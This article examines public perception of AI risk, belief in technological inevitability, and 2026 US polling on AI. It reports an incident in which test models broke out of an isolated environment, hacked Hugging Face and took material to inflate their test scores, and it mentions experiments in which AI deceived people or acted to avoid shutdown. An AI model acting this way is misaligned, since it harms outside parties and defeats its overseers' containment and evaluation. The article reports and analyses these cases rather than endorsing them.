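# Public perception of AI risk and the belief that technologies are inevitable

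## The question "why did we let this happen?"

Public perception of AI risk is what people believe about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and whether anyone can prevent it. Historians and philosophers of technology have argued for about a century over whether technologies arrive whatever people decide. Someone who believes this about AI may fear it a good deal and still see no point in opposing it. Both the fear and the belief in inevitability bear on the question people ask once a technology has done harm: why did we let this happen?

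In American debates about AI, the usual example is social media. The technologist Tristan Harris warned about it at the TED conference in 2017, and eight years later he returned to say that the harm had come and that companies could have prevented it. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) says people first dismissed the warnings as moral panic. When evidence of harm came in, they said this was simply what happens once the internet connects everyone. Harris replies that the companies made money by holding people's attention, designed their products to do so, and could have chosen otherwise ten years earlier. He then asks why we are now pursuing the current course on AI if everyone thinks it is insane. His answer is that many people believe it is inevitable.

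Politicians had drawn the comparison before him. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said at a hearing in May 2023 that Congress had failed on social media and now had to act on AI before the risks became real, as Roll Call reported in *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Others have imagined people looking back with blame. In *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*, the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, imagines the country in 2035 asking why no one learned the lessons. An expert who answered a question from Imagining the Digital Future in November 2023 said that today's children, who will never know a world without AI, "may never forgive us".

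By September 2026 an accident with AI had brought the question into the past tense. Models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had broken into another company's computers during a test. The commentator who wrote Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), on a conservative opinion site, wanted to know: "Why did the people in charge allow it to happen". The "we" has dropped out of that version, and with it one of the things that the usual wording takes for granted. There are four of them:

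- there is a harm;
- somebody could have foreseen it;
- another course was open;
- there was a "we" able to take that course.

The question "why did we let this happen?" assumes that harm occurred, that someone could have foreseen it, that there was an alternative, and that "we" had a choice. Each assumption can be false, or an interested party can claim that it is. Refiners sold leaded petrol from the 1920s, and for decades its makers could say that exhaust did the public no proven harm and that nobody could have known of any at the start. They could also say that no other additive cured engine knock so cheaply. Motorists could say that refiners and regulators, not they, had made the choice.

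When people ask "why did we let this happen?" after the fact, the harm is usually plain, and they argue over who knew what and when. Much of the harm from AI is still a forecast, so a sceptic can reject the question if it is asked now. But ignorance will be a poor excuse later, because the warnings are on record. Harris's example is the anxiety and depression of young people, which he presents as the result of social media, but researchers still dispute how much of it social media caused.

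Another weakness of foresight is that people who heed a warning may remove the evidence for it. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan passes on an acquaintance's theory about the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail as the date rolled over. According to the theory, engineers may have prevented the failures, but the public saw the lights stay on and concluded that the next worry about computers would also come to nothing. Noonan writes that people therefore accepted the damage the internet did, and are now accepting AI just as passively.

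### What "AI risk" covers

People use the term "AI risk" for very different things. In a single speech, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, talked about AI escaping human control, lost jobs, lost privacy, harm to children and damage to democratic institutions, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Harris lists chaos, dystopia, unemployment, surveillance and loss of control. A Chinese institute has sorted the threats into 94 classes. No list is generally accepted as authoritative, but it helps to ask who or what does the damage.

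- Present harms come from AI products in ordinary use. They include false answers, fabricated video of real people, and chatbots that do harm to the people who confide in them. One American mother campaigns because her son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot.
- Economic and political harms can follow even when the product does exactly what the buyer wanted. An employer replaces staff; a state watches its citizens more closely; a few companies gather wealth and power.
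- Misuse needs a person with bad intentions, who turns to AI for fraud, for breaking into computers or for making a biological weapon.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and that they cannot stop or correct it in time. Human extinction is the extreme case.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A cyberattack that no person ordered, for example, counts as loss of control rather than misuse. A system can also be dangerous without being clever. At a panel Sanders convened in April 2026, Zeng Yi, who heads the institute with the 94 classes, said that today's systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what the technology understands (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026).

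Worry about loss of control centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Systems that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer do. In late 2024 the public knew AI mainly as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. Two years later frontier models were solving long, multi-step problems on their own and writing code for the companies that built them, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

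Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary. The Associated Press describes it as a model that exceeds human-level intelligence, which could include a system only slightly ahead of people. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a much stricter definition when he told Sanders's panel that it would outperform humans at every job. He also said that companies are openly trying to build it without knowing how they would control it. As of December 2026, the Associated Press still described it as something companies might achieve.

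### Perceived risk and assessed risk

Psychologists who study risk distinguish perceived risk, the danger people feel, from the danger specialists calculate. Specialists typically multiply the estimated probability of a harm by its size. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that perceived risk is higher when people dread a harm, find it unfamiliar or have no say in their exposure to it, even where the expected number of deaths is small. Many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although cars kill far more people per mile.

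Such a gap does not prove the public foolish, because people who know nothing about a machine may know a lot about those who will run it. The Irish physicist J.D. Bernal made this point a few weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, in an article that The Nation recalled in *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. Officials were promising prosperity from atomic energy, and ordinary people doubted them. Bernal thought their doubt was reasonable because, although they might know little about atoms, "they have considerable experience of the behavior of men".

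There is also no solid assessment of AI's gravest harms to compare with the public's feelings about them. Fraud appears in police reports and job losses eventually appear in employment figures, but human extinction has no earlier cases to count, so an expert's estimate of its likelihood is also a judgement, though a better-informed one. Those judgements differ enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four members of Sanders's panel thought warnings like his were not overstated. Tegmark put the risk higher. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". But Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan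 on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that this is a "made-up risk" people have picked up from films. He said he could not rule it out, but ranked it with aliens landing tomorrow.

These figures are not directly comparable, even among those who are worried, because each man was estimating something different. Hinton was talking about the end of humanity, Tegmark about a collapse of civilisation if AI goes unregulated, and Amodei about a bad future in some broader sense.

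The disagreement with Kaplan is harder to resolve. If the harm is the death of about eight billion people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance comes to eight million expected deaths, so calling the probability "low" does not settle the question. Kaplan uses the example of aliens to object to this reasoning, because it would also oblige governments to prepare for every catastrophe that someone can imagine and no one can rule out. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is positive evidence that AI systems escape control, which is why an incident in July 2026 mattered much more than the damage it did would suggest.

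### From ChatGPT to the breach of Hugging Face

The public argument about AI risk, in its present form, is only about four years old.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and within months a very large public has used a capable AI system.
- 2023: Hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sign a statement that places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
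- April 2026: David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, tells Sanders's panel that three years of warnings have drawn little response from governments.
- July 2026: OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 30 July to 18 September 2026: Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclose that their own models hacked outside organisations during security tests. KTVU, in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, gives the dates.
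- September 2026: The heads of the leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord on safety with President Trump, and OpenAI halts the release of a new model.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic says that it will put off training its next model by at least six weeks.
- December 2026: Democrats prepare to take over Congress and to write rules for AI, against a president who dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

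The July breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack vulnerable software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and put them in an isolated environment with access to little except an internal service for downloading approved programs. The models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and took material that helped them score higher on the test, though the immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

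Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of a danger researchers had until then mostly described in theory. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much stronger models if nobody could contain this one.

Others disputed the description. In *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Common Dreams quoted Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI. She complained that words like "rogue" hide the duller explanation that engineers gave the models a badly designed goal and the tools to pursue it. In October, after several more disclosures, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) still cited critics who blamed such events on careless security at the companies.

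Khlaaf is right that the episode can be explained without assuming that the models had ambitions. Their task was to do well on a test, and they did. But attacking an outside company was not part of the task, and the agents kept at it over a weekend. If loss of control means that a system does serious things its operators did not want and did not stop in time, the breach qualifies, whether the fault lay in the model or in its containment. The breach is much weaker evidence for the larger fear that a system will resist correction because it has aims of its own.

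Either way, loss of control was now in the news. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, describes attention building after the breach and reaching a tipping point in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz has long argued that the danger is real, so he is not a neutral observer of its acceptance, but he quotes Nate Soares, a campaigner against superintelligence who used to struggle to get time with lawmakers. Soares said he had arranged to see one member of Congress, and about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

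The breach also shows how quickly a real case can test the four assumptions. It did cause harm, though the harm was modest, and Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. OpenAI's record on foresight looks bad. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. That account relies on anonymous workers, but Khlaaf's remarks to Booth also suggest that the risk was foreseeable. She said that digital isolation of this sort is notoriously insecure and that nuclear plants often physically disconnect their systems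 from the internet.

So another course existed, though it would have meant some delay. In the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues more generally that AI is a product, and that governments can regulate it or pause its deployment as they would any other. It is harder to say who the "we" in the question refers to. Booth reported in July that no law governed the security of AI systems that companies run internally. The people who could have chosen differently worked at OpenAI, and most of those now asking why it happened first heard of the test after it had gone wrong.

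## What the public believes about AI risk

Since ChatGPT appeared, pollsters have asked Americans about AI again and again, and newspapers tend to report each result as a measure of fear. The questions differ a good deal, though, and the same person can sound alarmed in answer to one and relaxed in answer to another. Polls on AI risk measure at least five things:

- General concern: whether people feel uneasy about AI, or think it will do more harm than good.
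- Views on pace: whether they think AI is developing too fast.
- Belief in catastrophe: whether they think AI could do harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction.
- Policy preference: what they would like governments and companies to do.
- Expectation: what they think will happen, whether or not they like it.

### General concern

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by calling random phone numbers between 19 and 23 March 2026. Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent were both. Fifty-five per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. In April 2025, those figures were 44 and 38 per cent. Answers also depended on what the AI was for. In education, 64 per cent expected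 more harm and 27 per cent more good, but opinion on health care was almost evenly split, at 45 and 43 per cent.

Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, but a Gallup survey with Bentley University did. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent said AI does more harm than good, 9 per cent said more good than harm, and 52 per cent said it does equal amounts of both. The two results may be compatible. If both samples held the same opinions, Quinnipiac's forced choice would have split Gallup's middle group into 16 points for "harm", 25 for "good" and 11 with no answer. This comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but it suggests that most Americans have mixed feelings about AI, and that the firmly negative outnumber the firmly positive by about four to one.

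The Pew Research Center found a similar balance among 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent a positive one. People were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. The Quinnipiac sample showed the same pattern on work. Seventy per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in employment were concerned about losing their own.

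Over the past year, concern has risen on every survey question about harm that was repeated with the same wording. The longer trend is less clear. Gallup found that 40 per cent of Americans thought AI does "more harm than good" in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026, so the latest figure is about the same as it was soon after ChatGPT came out. Meanwhile, about half of American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

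Slightly changing what a poll asks about can affect the results as much as leaving out a middle answer. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about "the future development" of AI, and 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. Two months later an Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society, and 25 per cent were optimistic and 51 per cent pessimistic, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Someone who expects the technology to improve quickly, and society to suffer as a result, could truthfully answer "optimistic" to Blue Rose and "pessimistic" to YouGov.

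Concern about AI is also widespread in polls that give people more freedom in how they answer, which suggests that pollsters aren't manufacturing it. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud, without a list of options, and still found widespread concern. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 citizens tick as many feelings as they liked, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical".

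### Other countries, experts and earlier technologies

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, among the highest shares of any country surveyed. In South Korea, the share was about one in six. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of existing research, also found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. According to the review, the surveys starkly under-represent the poorer parts of the world, so American opinion can't be taken as the world's.

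People who work on AI are more hopeful about it than the public is. In 2024, Pew asked American adults and about a thousand AI experts the same questions. More than half of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with about one in six of the public. Pew found its experts mainly through AI conferences, so many of them earn their living from the technology, which may make them both better informed and less impartial. The two groups hardly differed on regulation, and more than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough.

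Experts' optimism about AI doesn't mean they rule out disaster. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or some similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5 per cent. Among the public, people who say they know more about AI also tend to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. Of those who told Quinnipiac they knew "a great deal" about AI, 50 per cent were very concerned and 12 per cent very excited, compared with 31 and 3 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

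The public has also received AI less warmly than the internet. In 1999 most Americans told Pew that the internet had been a change for the better. Social media lost similar goodwill over time, and by 2020 about two-thirds of Americans thought it had a mostly negative effect on the country. Only a few years after most people first tried AI, public opinion of it is already closer to that of social media in 2020 than to that of the internet in 1999. The three questions were worded differently, and the one about AI concerned expected effects, while the others concerned effects so far. Still, few people dreaded social media when it was new, whereas a large part of the public already distrusts AI, and this difference is relevant to any prediction that AI will repeat the history of social media.

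### Whether AI is moving too fast

Polls agree most closely about pace. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which run a polling centre together, found in September 2026 that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. At the low end is a poll of voters that Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on the news site Semafor in the same month. The full range for 2026, in per cent, is:

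| Poll | Date | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February | 5,119 adults | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Blue Rose Research | March | 6,594 people on web panels | 57 | 26 | 2 | 15 |
| Economist/YouGov (Tech Newsday) | May | Americans | 71 | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | September | adults | 64 | 27 | 8 | – |
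| Semafor (Gold) | September | voters | 50 | – | – | – |

Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. The three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 per cent, so almost no one was recorded as unsure, yet nearly the same share said "too fast" in both polls. Undecided people seem to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they can't say they are unsure, so the 60-odd per cent who say "too fast" probably hold that view.

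About half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said AI was moving "too fast", but that answer doesn't show how much slower they want it to go. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people are relaxed about the pace because they feel they can't change it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the AP that the speed didn't bother her because once the ball is rolling it "progresses fast on its own".

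### How pollsters find the people who answer

Poll results differ partly because pollsters recruit people in different ways. Pew, Gallup and NORC invite people at random, mostly from lists of home addresses, to join a standing panel that isn't open to volunteers. Quinnipiac reaches people at random by telephone. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up on a website and usually answer surveys for small rewards. Blue Rose used web panels, as did *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, which studies and campaigns on AI regulation.

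Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers. If young men make up 6 per cent of a sample but 12 per cent of the country, each young man's answer counts twice. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weights based on the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and on how people voted in 2024. In the May CBS News/YouGov (2026) poll, YouGov weighted 2,064 adults by gender, age, race and education. Weighting corrects imbalances between groups but not within them. If the young men who answer surveys for money like technology more than other young men do, counting them twice doubles the error they introduce.

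Opt-in and random panels give opposite results on whether young people worry more about AI than older people do. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those over 64, and on Blue Rose's web panels the young were also the most optimistic. But on random panels, Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39 per cent of all adults, and the AP-NORC and Pew polls also found more worry among the young. The questions were not the same, and likely voters differ from adults in general, but the opt-in results look unreliable. Pew's tests have shown that opt-in panels are wrong most often about young adults, some of whom click through without reading, so I would not base any claim about young people's views of AI on an opt-in sample.

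Every poll also has a margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so a sample of 1,397 gives 2.6 points. Quinnipiac reports 3.3 because it allows for the precision lost through weighting. The formula assumes that participants were chosen at random, so a margin of error on an opt-in poll is much less informative than it appears.

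### Belief in catastrophe

In March 2026, PsyPost published *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026). Six months later, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about a Politico survey. The two surveys differ in almost every respect that matters, so the conflicting headlines don't imply that either survey was wrong or that public opinion changed over the summer.

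The first difference is the date. Hedrih was describing a paper that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano published in 2026, but they collected their answers in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release and before most of the events that have put loss of control in the news. Politico published its poll in September 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and during a run of public warnings from people inside the AI companies.

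The samples also differed. Guingrich and Graziano paid 402 people $12 each through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. All were between 18 and 65, and most were between 25 and 44. Half of them talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes just before the survey. This suited the study's purposes, but a pollster would avoid it because a friendly chat may well soften someone's view of AI.

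The surveys also worded their questions differently. Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. Politico asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, and its 63 per cent figure includes everyone who answered anything from "moderate" to "certain". People can think a risk is moderate without worrying about it, as many Californians do with the risk of a serious earthquake. Common Dreams nevertheless used the word "fear" in its headline about the Politico result.

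A third result falls between the two in date and size. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. The three results can't establish a trend because the polls asked different questions. Politico's poll is the better guide to beliefs in late 2026. It supports the claim that most Americans regard the destruction of humanity by AI as a real possibility, but not that most of them live in fear of it. In the same month, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is a much broader danger than extinction.

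### What people want done

Large majorities want more regulation. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's sample said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year before. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which questioned 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little, 22 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Even among heavy users of AI, 63 per cent said too little. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

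The public wants the government to regulate AI, but most people doubt it will do so well. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Support for stopping AI, even temporarily, is harder to measure because it depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

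The institute sensibly concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than they were calling for prohibition. But the institute wants regulation, and it wrote the options. The standards it offered would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and few people would vote against that. Its most striking figure, the 86 per cent who want a guaranteed "off switch", comes from an agree-or-disagree statement. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them, and this one mentioned no drawbacks.

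Other pollsters have met the same difficulty:

- A Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 offered a choice between careful development and speed to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose care. Nobody could choose both, though many politicians say they want both.
- Politico asked about pausing the development of more advanced models, and 48 per cent were in favour, while 31 per cent preferred to continue.
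- Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described a bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Anyone who liked the pause but not the ban had to give one answer to both.

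Support for some kind of pause ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending on the question. The middle of that range and the CBS finding are consistent with a public that would prefer AI development to continue more slowly under enforceable rules, but would accept a pause if the alternative were to carry on as now.

How far the parties seem to disagree also depends on the wording of the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on mandatory standards. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports the same gap on strict regulation, which 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans supported in August 2026. But when Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, which is partly a question about President Trump, 88 per cent of Democrats and 59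 per cent of Republicans said no.

### Expecting what they do not want

The fullest evidence on what Americans expect comes from a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, the physicist who spoke to Sanders's panel. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did the polling and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel.

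Bryson Gillette described two kinds of AI to respondents before asking about them. "Expert-level AI" can pursue complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, from running research projects to managing a company's strategy. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

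Seventy-five per cent of respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and 15 per cent expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 per cent. About half expected expert-level AI within two years, and about half expected superhuman AI within five. But 57 per cent thought that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, or that developers should wait until they could show it was safe and controllable. Sixty-four per cent thought the same about superhuman AI, including 30 per cent who said never. In a separate question, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5 per cent wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

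Bryson Gillette also gave people a 16-question test on what AI can already do and sorted them by score. In the table, "opposed for now" combines those who said "never" with those who said "not until it is safe".

| Per cent | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect expert-level AI to be developed | 75 | 86 | 74 | 59 |
| Expect it to be prevented | 15 | 8 | 16 | 26 |
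| Opposed for now | 57 | 71 | 58 | 45 |
| Expect superhuman AI to be developed | 67 | 77 | 66 | 54 |
| Expect it to be prevented | 23 | 15 | 24 | 31 |
| Opposed for now | 64 | 72 | 64 | 49 |

The people with the best scores were the most likely both to expect these systems and to oppose them under present conditions. If 77 per cent of high scorers expect superhuman AI and 72 per cent oppose it for now, at least 49 per cent must do both. The minimum overlap for expert-level AI is 57 per cent. In the whole sample, it is about a third for either kind of AI.

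Some of those people may see no conflict, since someone who wants developers to wait for proof of safety, and expects them to, can consistently give both answers. The conflict is between wanting proof of safety and expecting none. About half of the sample thought expert-level AI would arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards, and 57 per cent were opposed for now, so the two groups must overlap by at least about 7 per cent of the sample. The true figure is almost certainly much higher, because an overlap that low would require nearly everyone who expects this outcome to favour it. Bryson Gillette did not publish the cross-tabulation that would show the exact figure.

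The link between knowledge and expectation is also weaker than it looks. Two of the test questions were about whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to avoid being shut down. Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as correct. This is defensible, because researchers have seen both behaviours in experiments, but it raises the scores of people who are worried about AI. The pattern also changes when people rate their own knowledge. Of those who called themselves advanced or expert, 36 per cent expected that something would prevent superhuman AI, against 17 per cent of those with a basic understanding. Nearly half of the advanced or expert group also supported unrestricted development. They may know something the others do not, or they may overrate their knowledge. Rutgers University likewise found that people's estimates of their own knowledge of AI did not match what they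 knew.

The survey's results call for caution. Its reported margin of error, 2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,000, which makes no allowance for weighting. In describing superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This gave people who had never thought about the matter a reason to expect it. The description did mention benefits as well as risks, and 67 per cent of respondents called solving major scientific problems a good reason to build superhuman AI, so the description did not simply promote the sponsor's view.

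People could also support several policies at once, including some that conflict. Seventy-three per cent backed "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 per cent backed an immediate pause, so at least 37 per cent backed both. They probably meant that they wanted more caution, whatever form it took.

Bryson Gillette polled again at the end of September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and that 61 per cent believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The drop from 64 to 58 per cent does not show that opposition fell, because the first survey covered all adults and gave them the choice of waiting until the technology was safe, while the second covered voters and asked whether they were opposed.

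Most Americans expect companies to build systems that they would rather see delayed or never built. People can expect this without thinking that nobody could prevent it. Bryson Gillette asked people what would happen, not what could happen, and counted both technical failure and government action as things that might prevent advanced AI. A few of the people who spoke to the AP went further. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, expects driverless trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve."

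## How opinion about AI risk forms

People have opinions about AI risk even though nobody has experienced the worst outcomes they fear and few poll respondents have read the technical arguments about them. Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how people judge dangers they have never experienced, and communication researchers have spent nearly as long studying how the news changes what people worry about. Most of this research predates chatbots, but much of it applies to AI.

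### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to judge the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. A group of students and a group from the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The two lay groups also guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so they must have based their rankings on more than the number of deaths.

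Psychologists had people rate hazards on nine scales, such as whether people run the risk by choice, whether they can control it, whether science understands it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Ratings on some of the scales rose and fell together, so a statistical method called factor analysis could reduce the nine to two dimensions, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair in whom it hits, or dangerous to future generations. It scores high on the unknown if it is new, if nobody can see it at work, if its effects come late, or if scientists don't understand it. Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

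Researchers who repeated the exercise almost forty years later got nearly the same ranking of hazards, and dread counted for even more. Slovic's two dimensions, dread and "unknown", have held up less well. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, the largest set so far, including artificial intelligence. Their nine scales together explained about 82 per cent of the differences in how risky people found the hazards. But one dimension, close to dread, accounted for most of this, and qualities such as newness belonged with it at least as much as with a separate "unknown" dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, a study of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines for both, found that lack of control and involuntary exposure sometimes formed a third dimension. The finding that dread predicts perceived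 risk is therefore more secure than the division into two dimensions.

Surveys have asked about some of these qualities, but separately and in different words, so they place AI only roughly on Slovic's map. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey in which Americans rated their agreement with four statements about harm from 1 to 7. They agreed most that AI may harm future generations (an average of 5.07) and people in the United States (4.94), less that it may harm them personally (4.39), and least that it is likely to cause human extinction (3.86). Danger to future generations and lack of control both contribute to dread, and most Americans told CBS News in September 2026 that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. On the other dimension, AI is new, its gravest effects lie in the future, and the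 scientists who build it disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Together, these qualities put AI in the same corner of the map as radioactive waste.

Giving AI a single position on Slovic's scales overlooks the difference between the systems people use and the ones they fear. The many Americans who use chatbots do so by choice and can often see the mistakes for themselves, which makes chatbots a mild hazard on those scales. The systems people dread are ones that hardly anyone outside a few companies has used. Someone can therefore enjoy ChatGPT and want to ban superintelligence without contradicting themselves, and the mixed feelings that pollsters keep finding may partly be feelings about two different kinds of AI.

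Numerical estimates probably play a small part in how people form opinions about AI risk. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European review written for food-safety officials, cites evidence that people are unconcerned by a yearly risk of death of about one in a million, and that most find one in a thousand unacceptable. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or something similarly permanent. Spread evenly over fifty years, that is one in a thousand a year. Someone who accepted the estimate would have grounds for alarm even without feeling dread, but few people are likely to have made this calculation.

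### Liking, disliking and the affect heuristic

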